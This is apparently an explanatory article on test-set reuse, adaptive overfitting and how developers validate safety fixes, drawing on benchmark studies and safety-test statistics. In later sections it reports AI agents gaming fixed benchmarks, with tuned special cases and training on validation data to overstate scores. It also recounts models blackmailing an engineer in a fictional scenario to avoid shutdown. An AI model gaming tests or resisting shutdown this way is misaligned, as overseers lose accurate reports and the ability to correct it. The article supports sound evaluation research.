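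The system saves labels because successive models often give mostly the same answers. If two models differ on at most 10% of examples, estimating the difference in their accuracy to within one point takes about 67,000 labels for 32 fully adaptive rounds. Renggli and colleagues tested this on eight successive models from a competition to recognize emotions in text. The standard inequality would have required more than 44,000 examples even without feedback. With the new method, the 5,509 available examples were enough for an error of two points without feedback and 2.2 points with it. A targeted safety fix might also leave most results unchanged, but someone would have to grade the new replies to find out, because a chatbot rarely words its answers the same way twice.

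When a test set has used up its budget, the system raises an alarm and requests a new one. Developers can then use the old set to build new models. Splitting a safety test follows the same principle, since the items are still useful after they stop being valid as a test. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes a related system that warns developers about overfitting during development. That system gave the same guarantees as methods based on resampling, but used test sets about one-tenth the size.

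### Reuse budgets for medical devices

Makers of medical software have a similar problem, because they often improve a product after release and labelled patient data are scarce. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a model and tested each on the same 100 observations. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and looked for further changes in the same directions as those that had.

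When each test allowed a 10% chance of error and made no correction for reuse, the procedure approved at least one harmful change in 75% of the simulations. By the end, its results indicated that the model had improved by at least 0.02 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but the model had actually worsened by 0.025 on average. The procedures that corrected for possible histories limited the chance of approving any harmful change to the intended 10%.

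The simplest correction divides the error allowance equally among all 2^*k* − 1 possible tests, which makes it hard to approve good changes. Feng and colleagues instead pass the allowance from each approved change on to later tests. If the change was acceptable, approving it was not an error, so its share of the allowance is still unused. If it was not acceptable, the procedure has already made an error, and later mistakes do not add to the chance of making at least one.

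The developer can also decide in advance which histories of test results get the largest share of the allowance. A developer who expects every version to pass can give the whole allowance to the first test and carry it forward after each success. On a 1,000-item safety test, the limit would stay at 0.30% as long as every version had a clean run, but the first failure would leave no allowance for further tests. This suits a finished product with occasional updates much better than a model that still needs repairs.

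In a second simulation, a developer submitted up to 15 changes, most of them improvements, and the test set had 800 observations. Equal division approved two changes on average, passing on the allowance approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. In the best method, the developer wrote down in advance how the model would probably change, and the correction was smaller when the actual changes were similar to that plan. The methods ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues applied them to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, using 500 intensive-care admissions as the test set.

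Several members of that team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose 2022 guidance covers software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. The guidance discourages reusing test cases. Companies that still want to reuse them should draw the cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, retire outdated cases, and set a small fixed limit on how often they use each one. The software's developers must not see the test images, and a log should record who used the data and what results they received.

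The guidance doesn't give a number for the limit, and it lets developers see summary results. Under the formula for safety tests, a test supports far fewer rounds when developers see an exact score after each one than when they see only a pass or fail, so a small limit makes sense. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* shows that, in simulations, scores rise well above true performance as developers repeatedly retrain models and test them on the same small dataset. Thresholdout, an algorithm that reveals holdout scores only when they differ from training scores, reduced this bias but made the reported scores less certain.

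The FDA also asks companies that reuse data to report results separately for old and new cases. If the software does much better on the old ones, the company may have tuned it to them. The calculation of possible histories cannot show whether this happened, because losing a guarantee does not prove overfitting. The chatbot engineers, for example, made a real improvement that their rerun could not measure. A fairly small number of new items can help show whether a repair worked. If the repaired chatbot still fails 2.4% of the time, 200 fresh prompts would produce about five failures, with less than a 1% chance of producing none.

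## Why have heavily reused benchmarks overfitted so little?

On a 1,000-item test, a majority vote of 100 coin-toss filters gains 10 points without any skill. Researchers have tried far more than 100 models on the best-known machine-learning benchmarks, usually with access to exact scores. Since 2018, several groups have measured how much those scores differ from true performance and found a much smaller gap than the worst case allows.

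### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors receive the test items without labels and submit a prediction for each one. Kaggle randomly divides the items into a public part and a private part. It shows scores on the public part throughout the competition and uses the private part only after the deadline, to pick the winner. Both parts come from the same population, so a gap between the two scores can come only from luck or adaptation to the public part, not from distribution shift.

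Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and about 249,000 public test items. On a two-class test of that size, a vote of 35,247 coin-toss filters would gain about 12 points on the public score. The real submissions had nearly the same accuracy on the public and private parts of the test set, even among the 10% with the best public scores.

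In most of the 34 competitions, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and private scores were higher about as often as public ones. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split into public and private items was not properly random. Three others had only about 100 to 200 items in the public or private part. The fifth had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. A safety test that rewords a few scenarios many times likewise has few independent items.

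A more sensitive check did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often dividing the test items at random would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top 10% of submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But on tests this large, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance, and the largest overstatement among top submissions in the four busiest competitions was about one point.

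The comparison uses scores rather than changes in rank, because teams with nearly equal scores can swap many places by chance. The setting is also unusually favourable, since Kaggle's competitors know that the private items decide the prize and that they gain nothing by inflating their public score. A developer that reruns its only safety test is not also scored on private items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, and few safety tests are that large.

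### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nobody had held back private test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. Researchers had to build new test sets by repeating the original data-collection process. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. Their later, larger study of both benchmarks found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

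Recht and colleagues tested whether a decade of tuning on the same images had caused these drops by comparing older models with newer ones. Newer models followed more rounds of testing, so they had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. If adaptation had caused the drops, gains on the old images would have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

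That left the choice of images as the most likely explanation, and a second experiment showed that it could easily be the cause. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many paid workers had to agree that an image matched its label. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it.

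The comparison of old and new models could miss overfitting in two ways. Recht and colleagues point out that it would not detect overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. A harder test can also widen the gap between good models. In the simple model of image difficulty that they describe, new images that lower a 95% score to 87% would lower a 90% score to 78%, so a five-point lead would grow to nine points without any adaptation. Some overfitting could have reduced that lead and still left it above five points.

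Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the first gap to a flaw in the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but only about ten workers had judged each image. The pool of new candidates contained more poor images than ImageNet did, so a candidate that nine of ten workers accepted was more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet image with the same result. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers accepted 85.2% of labels for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. This mismatch accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points that models lost on average. The other 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could be adaptive overfitting or some further difference between the images. Overfitting therefore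 inflated scores on this heavily used test by roughly a few points at most, on average.

### Tuning directly on the test set

In a replication, researchers have to infer overfitting from results that other people produced over many years. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers caused it on purpose. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. In each run, the researchers divided the data at random and trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They then picked the model with the best score on a separate validation set, as textbooks recommend, and the model with the best score on the test set. The difference between the two models' test scores is the gain from selecting on the test set.

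They repeated this 30 times for each of eight model designs on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial dataset), and MRPC (a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing).

| Benchmark | Average gain for each design | Runs with no gain | Changes in the ranking of eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 48% | none |
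| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% | none |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% | one pair of neighbours |

The other two benchmarks also test language understanding. The ranking stayed the same on one, and two adjacent entries swapped places on the other. When a run showed no gain, it was usually because the same model scored highest on both sets. For most designs, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. In a check on one design with larger test sets, raising the number of models per run from 30 to 100 made little difference.

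Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a comparison as long as everyone does it. This is only partly reassuring for a safety test. Adding a point to every model's score leaves a leaderboard's ranking unchanged, but a one-point error is too large for a developer who wants to show a failure rate below 0.3%. The experiment also covers only the mildest kind of reuse. Random search fixes all 30 candidates before any are scored, so the gain comes from picking the luckiest one. Fregonara and colleagues note that search methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps, and that inflation may build up when many groups share a test.

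### Similar models, many classes and cautious analysts

Several researchers have tried to explain why reusing test sets does much less damage in practice than theory permits. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. Models that succeed and fail on the same items are also lucky on the same items, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than their number suggests.

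Under the standard calculation, a developer who fixes the models in advance can test about 257,000 of them on 50,000 images and keep every score within one point of its true value. The observed similarity between models raises that number fourfold. The stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent raises it to about 100 million. These gains are modest for a developer who chooses each model using earlier results. With one bit of feedback per round, the number of possible models doubles each time, so the fourfold gain allows only two more rounds and the larger gain eight or nine. Similarity could help more if all the models a developer might ever submit fell into a few groups of near-copies, but Mania and colleagues measured it only among models that somebody actually trained.

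An attacker who must choose among many possible labels also learns less from each score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* tested this on ImageNet with attacks that started from a model about 75% accurate. The best attack considered only the two labels the model rated most likely for each image, which brings the problem close to the two-class case. It gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, while the majority-vote attack on a two-class test of the same size would gain about 10. Having many classes probably helped limit overfitting on ImageNet, but it cannot explain every case, because forty of the Kaggle competitions used a score designed for two-class problems and also showed little overfitting.

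Blum and Hardt suggested that careful analysts protect a test without meaning to. If they use it only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore everything else, they behave as if the Ladder were in place. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records which score differences a researcher ignored. Recht and colleagues considered both this explanation and the possibility that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, and found little evidence to favour either. The Ladder's guarantee is far too loose to explain gaps of a point or less by itself.

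### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

A successful model may depend very little on the test set, even after its developer has scored hundreds of runs on it. The developer may have kept only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a training method and a learning rate. If so, the final strategy has a small description length and can encode little about the quirks of the particular test items.

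Bertran and colleagues tested this idea by replacing human researchers with AI agents, whose memory an experimenter can erase. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An *explorer* built models for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score after each one. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read the full history and described the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A fresh *reproducer* then received that description and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code or notes, so it could learn about the validation items only from the description.

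The eight datasets covered census data, artificial gene data, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and predictions of which chatbot reply people prefer. At 38 of 41 records, a reproducer with a 32-token description matched the explorer. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One successful description for CIFAR-10 just listed the layers of a standard image network and four or five training settings. In a separate language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Compressing this strategy to 16 tokens did not reduce performance, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the description no longer gave details such as the batch size.

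The descriptions did carry information. Reproducers given a blank description did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never came close to its later records. The explorers' scores on a holdout that no agent saw stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

However, the match between explorer and reproducer was loose, since a reproducer passed if its score was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms. For a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, that allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, more than enough to hide the small amounts of overfitting that other studies have found. The formal guarantee is weaker still. With 5,000 validation items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the description-length bound for 32 tokens gives a margin of about 20 points, because it must cover every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The bound also applies to the reproducer's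 model, not the explorer's.

Another difficulty is that a description is short only for a reader who already knows the subject. Bertran and colleagues build on earlier work by Arora and Zhang, who imagined a reader with expert knowledge but no information from results on the benchmark. Claude doesn't fit that description for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because years of results on those tests helped decide which methods became standard. The name of a standard method may therefore carry more information about the test than its length suggests.

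Bertran and colleagues also tested whether compression can fail by applying it to the runs in which the explorer agents could read the validation examples. On several of these tasks, the researchers had cut the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and they had added wrong labels to two datasets. The agents soon began training on the validation examples, and they overstated their results by more than 10% at 38 of 102 records.

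Reproducers could not match any of those 38 inflated scores, even with 128 tokens. Their results followed the explorers' holdout scores instead. At the other 64 records, the reproducer fell short six times, so the method caught every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged about 9% of the records that weren't inflated. This is good evidence that short descriptions reveal when a model has trained on its test set. We don't yet know whether they would reveal the milder adaptation that comes from watching scores, because the ordinary runs contained almost none.

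### Which explanations carry over to safety fixes?

In the usual benchmark workflow, developers use the same fixed training data for every model, and test results influence only how they design and train the models. Engineers who fix a chatbot often change the data too, by writing new examples based on the prompts it failed. This can give the model much more information about the test.

Similarity between models offers little protection when engineers repair a chatbot by studying the prompts it failed. The chatbot that failed 40 of 1,000 prompts and its repaired version get the same result on the other 960, so they agree on 96% of items, compared with 85% for a typical pair of ImageNet models. Yet in the example with 80 kinds of weakness, the rerun understated the failure rate by 2.4 points, because the two versions differ on exactly the prompts that the engineers had read. Having many possible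 labels does not help either, because everyone knows that the right response to every harmful request is a refusal. Blum and Hardt's explanation does not fit this case, because it requires engineers to ignore small differences, and engineers who study each failed transcript are reacting to single items.

Short strategies offer the best hope of a useful limit on the failure rate, but only for some kinds of fix. Suppose that before the first run the team lists 100 general changes it might make, such as training longer on refusals or adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions. The engineers can read every failed prompt before choosing one, because the repaired model will be one of 100 possible models. By the formula for clean runs, a rerun of 1,000 items with no failures limits the failure rate to about 0.76%. If they choose from the same list five times in a row, the limit rises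 to 2.6%. There is no useful limit if the team instead writes thousands of new examples that answer particular failures, because it could have written too many different datasets, including ones that contain every failed prompt in slightly altered form.

A large dataset can still have a short description. The engineers might have generated 5,000 examples from one instruction, such as "write requests that hide a harmful question inside a role-play, and refuse them". A developer could check whether that instruction is enough to reproduce the repair, using the method Bertran and colleagues applied to their agents. A second team that has never seen the test would write its own examples from the instruction and retrain the original model on them. The developer would then run the test on the retrained model. If this second model fails many prompts that the first one passed, the first repair probably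 depended on details of the test items. The check requires another round of training, and it works only if the second team and any AI model it uses have had no prior exposure to the test.

Passing this check would not show that the repair was complete. In the example with 80 kinds of weakness, the engineers could describe their repair as a list of the 31 or 32 kinds they had seen. A second team could follow that list without reading any failed prompts, and its model would also pass the rerun, although neither team had repaired the other kinds. Even if someone had known all 80 kinds in advance, the engineers could have repaired any combination of them, which gives 2^80 possible models. The limit is then 5.8%, higher than the 4% failure rate before the repair.

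## Do automated search and many criteria use up a test faster?

The reassuring results from Kaggle, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from tests that ranked models by a single score, where people mostly chose the next model by hand. Safety tests now often differ in both respects. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tool in which one AI model questions another and a third grades the conversation, comes with over 170 scenarios and 38 behaviours to grade from 1 to 10.

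Many grades make it harder to say which model is best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Which model looks safer depends on how much weight the reader gives each behaviour.

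### How many models can be best?

The Ladder protects a test because competitors learn something new only when a submission sets a record, and few records are possible with a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard with several criteria. Users choose how to weight the criteria, and the organizer reports the best score so far under that weighting. In the paper's example, a developer submits three models in the order shown. The figures are error rates, so lower is better.

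| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, B beats A by 10 points, and C sets no record. But if only the second criterion counts, C beats both earlier models by at least 30 points. A leaderboard that supports both weightings therefore has to report something about all three models.

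*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting. The three models above form such a sequence for a margin of 10 points. With the same margin and a single criterion, the maximum is 11 models, because an error rate can fall by 10 points only ten times between 100% and zero. With ten criteria that users may look at only one at a time, the maximum is 101.

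If users may combine the criteria in any proportion, the capacity at a small enough fixed margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria. This is because the models' results can lie on a curved surface, like the outside of a ball, where each result is the furthest out in its own direction. Each added criterion makes room for many more directions.

### How capacity determines the size of the test

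A large capacity weakens the test because the organizer must report an accurate score whenever a model becomes the best so far. An attacker can plan a long sequence of such models in advance and add a small random component to each. If that component is small compared with the margin, each model becomes the best whatever the random component turns out to be, and its reported score reveals how well that component happened to do on the test items. Every submission then reveals as much as it would on a test that reports exact scores, so the lower bounds for adaptive queries apply.

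Let *d* be the number of criteria. For a fixed margin of error and level of confidence, Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of test items needed for *k* submissions grows as

$$n=\begin{cases}\Theta(\log k) & \text{for any fixed } d,\\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{once } d \ge C\log k,\end{cases}$$

where Θ means "in proportion to" and *C* is a constant. The first line hides a factor that rises exponentially with *d*, so a few more criteria can make a test much less reusable. In the worst case, about log *k* criteria are enough to remove the Ladder's main advantage over answering every query.

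The constant can be small. In a simulation with 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria (three times the base-2 logarithm of 4,096) were enough to reveal how lucky each of the 4,095 coin-toss predictors was. The attacker then combined the lucky ones. The 90th-percentile error was more than four times the error on a single-score leaderboard with the same predictors.

Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not avoid the √*k* penalty. An attacker can submit a model whose score includes an unknown amount of luck alongside one whose score is known, and see which wins. Repeating this with different known scores narrows down the unknown score. Sun and colleagues' REUSE method also reveals only decisions, but it evaluates every candidate on one fixed score.

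Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, publishes a model's scores, with noise added, only if they improve on the earlier ones by a margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. Apart from smaller terms, the number of test items it needs grows with the square root of the frontier capacity, which may be much smaller than *k*. An organizer can reduce the capacity by permitting fewer weightings. If the organizer fixes a single weighting in advance, the test is as reusable as one with a single criterion.

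### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two existing language models that tend to fail on different prompts, and built *routers* that send each prompt to one of the two by coin toss. An attacker submitted 2,048 models to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other three, and nearly all of these models were random routers.

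With rich feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall average only when it set a new record. In both cases, the attacker's final step was to combine the promising routers by majority vote to decide where to send each prompt.

The table shows results from 250 random splits of the items into a reused part and a held-out part. The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published average and the best average on held-out items, and the table gives its 90th percentile in percentage points. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

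| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, rich feedback | Score gap, single score | False winners, rich feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
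| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, an average of 1,018 random routers produced feedback when the attacker could see task scores, but only 2.2 did when just a record average counted. On HELM Lite, the attacker learned almost nothing about the random routers from the single score, so the 2.00-point gap there must be nearly all ordinary sampling error. The difference between the two kinds of feedback therefore measures the harm better than the full 8.36 points.

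Requiring a clear improvement helped only partly. When a HELM Capabilities submission had to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting, the attack still produced false winners in 66.8% of trials, compared with 8.4% for a single score. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but very large ones also hid real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks, and few honest developers would submit thousands of random routers. But a developer who keeps every change that improves any one category, and then merges the changes, does something similar on a smaller scale. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the gains on fresh items. The results also weaken Blum and Hardt's explanation for the good record of older benchmarks, because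 analysts who respond only to clear improvements can still respond very often when a test has many categories.

### What happens when AI models search against a fixed score?

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied AI models that repeatedly test and improve kernels, which are programs that do heavy calculations on a graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working kernel and tried to make it faster. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

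In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new version of the program and received its speed on three measured settings. The new version replaced the old one if it gave correct results and had a better overall score. After the last round, Gallego ran the surviving program on a held-out setting, such as a new problem size. Nobody told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions required programs that work for any setting.

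In 53 of 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. Sixteen of those 53 programs (30%) failed on the held-out setting, where they were less than 5% faster or gave wrong results. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the original program was already running near the hardware's limit there. The other 14 belong to three of the four types in the table. Programs of the remaining type, which have special code for a disclosed setting, passed the held-out test.

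| Type of failure | Cases | Example | Speed on measured settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the measured case is well tuned | 9 | A cryptographic check with a fast path for equations of degree 2 | 8.1 times the original | 0.90 times |
| B: an unused part of the program is wrong | 2 | A table-lookup proof with a wrong constant for another number system | 36.5 times | wrong result |
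| C: special code for a disclosed setting | 4 | A hashing program with a branch for the setting named in the task description | 10.4 times | 15.7 times |
| D: the method suits only the measured data | 3 | A program tuned for evenly spread data and then given very uneven data | 6.9 times | 1.02 times |

Most of the type A programs contained a visible condition, such as "if the degree is 2". The program with the worst slowdown in a cryptographic task had no such condition. Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten a multiplication routine that the program used three times per calculation in the measured settings but fifteen times in the held-out setting. The extra uses overloaded the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to about a third of the original. The model never mentioned the held-out setting in its recorded reasoning.

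An AI model assigned the failure types, which is a possible weakness. A second AI grader that had not seen the first grades agreed on the failure type in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether the program had gamed the test in 18 of 21.

The 30% reflects distribution shift as well as adaptive overfitting, because the held-out settings were deliberately different from the measured ones. Some models might also have tuned their programs to the three known settings on the first attempt, without any feedback. This may explain the contrast with Bertran and colleagues, whose agents kept nearly all their gains on new items from the same population when they saw only scores.

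Gallego used the description-length argument to show how little protection a test with three settings gives. The test would need about 530 randomly drawn settings to keep the error within a tenth of the scoring range over ten rounds if the model were told only which version was better. With the detailed speeds that the models were actually given, it would need about 67,000.

### Removing the disclosed setting

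Three task descriptions had named the held-out setting by mistake. Gallego ran new searches on those tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the setting removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs contained special code for the named setting. Removing the setting from the descriptions eliminated this code in all four cases.

The number of programs that passed the held-out test hardly changed, going from seven of nine before the removal to eight afterwards. Gallego emphasizes one cryptographic task, on which GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed when the model was told the setting, but only 0.68 times when it was not. But the other two models failed the same task with the disclosure and succeeded without it. Gallego ran each combination only once, so chance could explain any of these differences. The experiment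 is good evidence that disclosure led to the special code, but much weaker evidence about how much the code inflated the results.

In one program, GPT-5.5 included code for the held-out setting even though the description no longer mentioned that setting. The setting was a hash length that a well-known signature standard uses. GPT-5.5 tuned the code equally well for the other lengths, and the program was fast on all of them. But a model can evidently prepare for a hidden setting if that setting belongs to a short public list.

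### Rules for choosing a held-out test

Gallego recommends checking whether task descriptions disclose any settings, and assuming that a model can guess any setting from a short, predictable list. The held-out setting should come from a range too large to list. In one of Gallego's calculations, drawing the setting from about 100,000 sizes limited the inflation to around an eighth of what a short list allowed. A large range works against programs that name particular settings, but not against methods tuned to the measured data (type D), which need no special code for a setting.

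Rules against gaming had little effect in these experiments. One task description banned writing a setting's value into the program as a constant, so the winning program read the value from its input and branched on it. Searching the code for such branches is an easy first check, but it would have missed the slow multiplication routine. Gallego therefore recommends running the finished program on settings it could not have been tailored to.

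The held-out run should also measure what the developer wants to improve. Eight of the nine type A programs gave correct results on the held-out setting but ran more slowly than the original, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone. Gallego also advises reporting why each case failed as well as how many did, because the 30% counts harmless cases as failures and programs built for a disclosed setting as successes.

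Most of these rules also apply to safety tests, although the code search does not when engineers repair a model by retraining it. Developers would then have to look for the same faults in the model's behaviour. For example, a chatbot might refuse harmful requests in the tested style of role-play but comply in other styles, which would resemble a type A failure. A test that only measures refusals of harmful requests would also miss a chatbot that has started to refuse harmless ones. A held-out set that only rewords the same few scenarios would be a weak check, because anyone who has seen the old set could guess what is in the new one.

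### Many verdicts in each round

A safety test usually has to show that a model is good enough on every behaviour, not that it is the best under some weighting, so Allouah and Duchi's theorem does not apply directly. But the formula for clean runs shows a similar effect. Suppose a test has 1,000 independent scenarios, a scenario counts as failed if the model fails on any behaviour, and testing stops at the first run with no failures. The table shows the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence when that clean run comes in the second or tenth round.

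| What engineers learn after a failed round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model failed | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Pass or fail for each of 10 behaviours | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Pass or fail for each of 38 behaviours | 2.9% | 24% |
| A grade from 1 to 10 for each of 38 behaviours | 9.0% | no useful limit |

Ten separate verdicts weaken the test about as much as an exact count of failures, because ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. The effect is larger in a suite with only 170 scenarios. If we treat those scenarios as a random sample, one clean run puts an upper limit of 1.8% on the failure rate. The limit rises to about 17% if engineers first see 38 verdicts, fix the model and then get a clean run.

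The formula counts every combination of verdicts as possible, including many that would never occur, so these limits are probably too pessimistic for ordinary repairs. Splitting the suite into an open and a sealed part avoids most of the wear, as long as engineers get only one overall verdict from the sealed part, not one for each behaviour. Publishing the sealed results for each behaviour later would count as new feedback.

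AI agents make extra rounds easy to run, but these rounds do little damage when each returns only a single overall verdict. Agents that work on safety benchmarks often receive much more feedback than that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents received separate scores on three to five benchmarks, over roughly 150 scored attempts for each kind of failure. After that much feedback, counting the possible feedback histories gives no useful limit on overfitting, so the evidence for the repairs has to come from tests the agents did not optimize for.

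## What happened when developers trained against their own safety tests?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers checked their main fixes on both the kind of test that had exposed the problem and a broader audit, so we can see how each fix affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

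### Training on scenarios like the test

The test consisted of three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Its initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail work, so it could not have learned about the scenarios from the web.

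Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix of training the model on more scenarios of the same kind. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, and used about 10,000 conversations in which an AI judge found that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

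The researchers then improved the answers by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

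Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations, although the problem looks almost completely fixed when judged on the honeypots alone.

This was probably not adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. The developers trained the model on new scenarios that resembled the test, so it would most likely have passed fresh honeypots too, but it had not learned to behave better in other kinds of situations. Recht and colleagues would call this a distribution gap, and neither fresh items from the same population nor the limits for each type of feedback could have revealed it.

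Kutasov and colleagues consider such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still think training directly on a narrow fault is sensible, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). But they regard the blackmail as a symptom of a much broader problem.

### A repair that looked unlike the test

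In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and suggests ways to speed up the human decision.

Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the honeypot rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour among those compared on an older version of the audit. Much of the effect came from the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Without this step, the honeypot rate was 19%.

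Claude generated the advice conversations from the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, so they were not independent of the original problem. But the summary contains far less information about the test than thousands of imitation honeypots do. The low honeypot score after training on the advice conversations is therefore evidence that the model generalised what it learned to a new kind of situation, whereas the same score after honeypot training shows mainly that the model had learned to handle honeypots.

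The researchers also used honeypot scores to compare many versions of their datasets, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 1%. Picking the best of a few dozen versions could easily improve the score by a point or two through luck, but could hardly explain a fall of 21 points.

Other training texts were even less like the test. In one experiment, training on a large collection of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. This matters because developers often continue training a model after fixing a safety problem.

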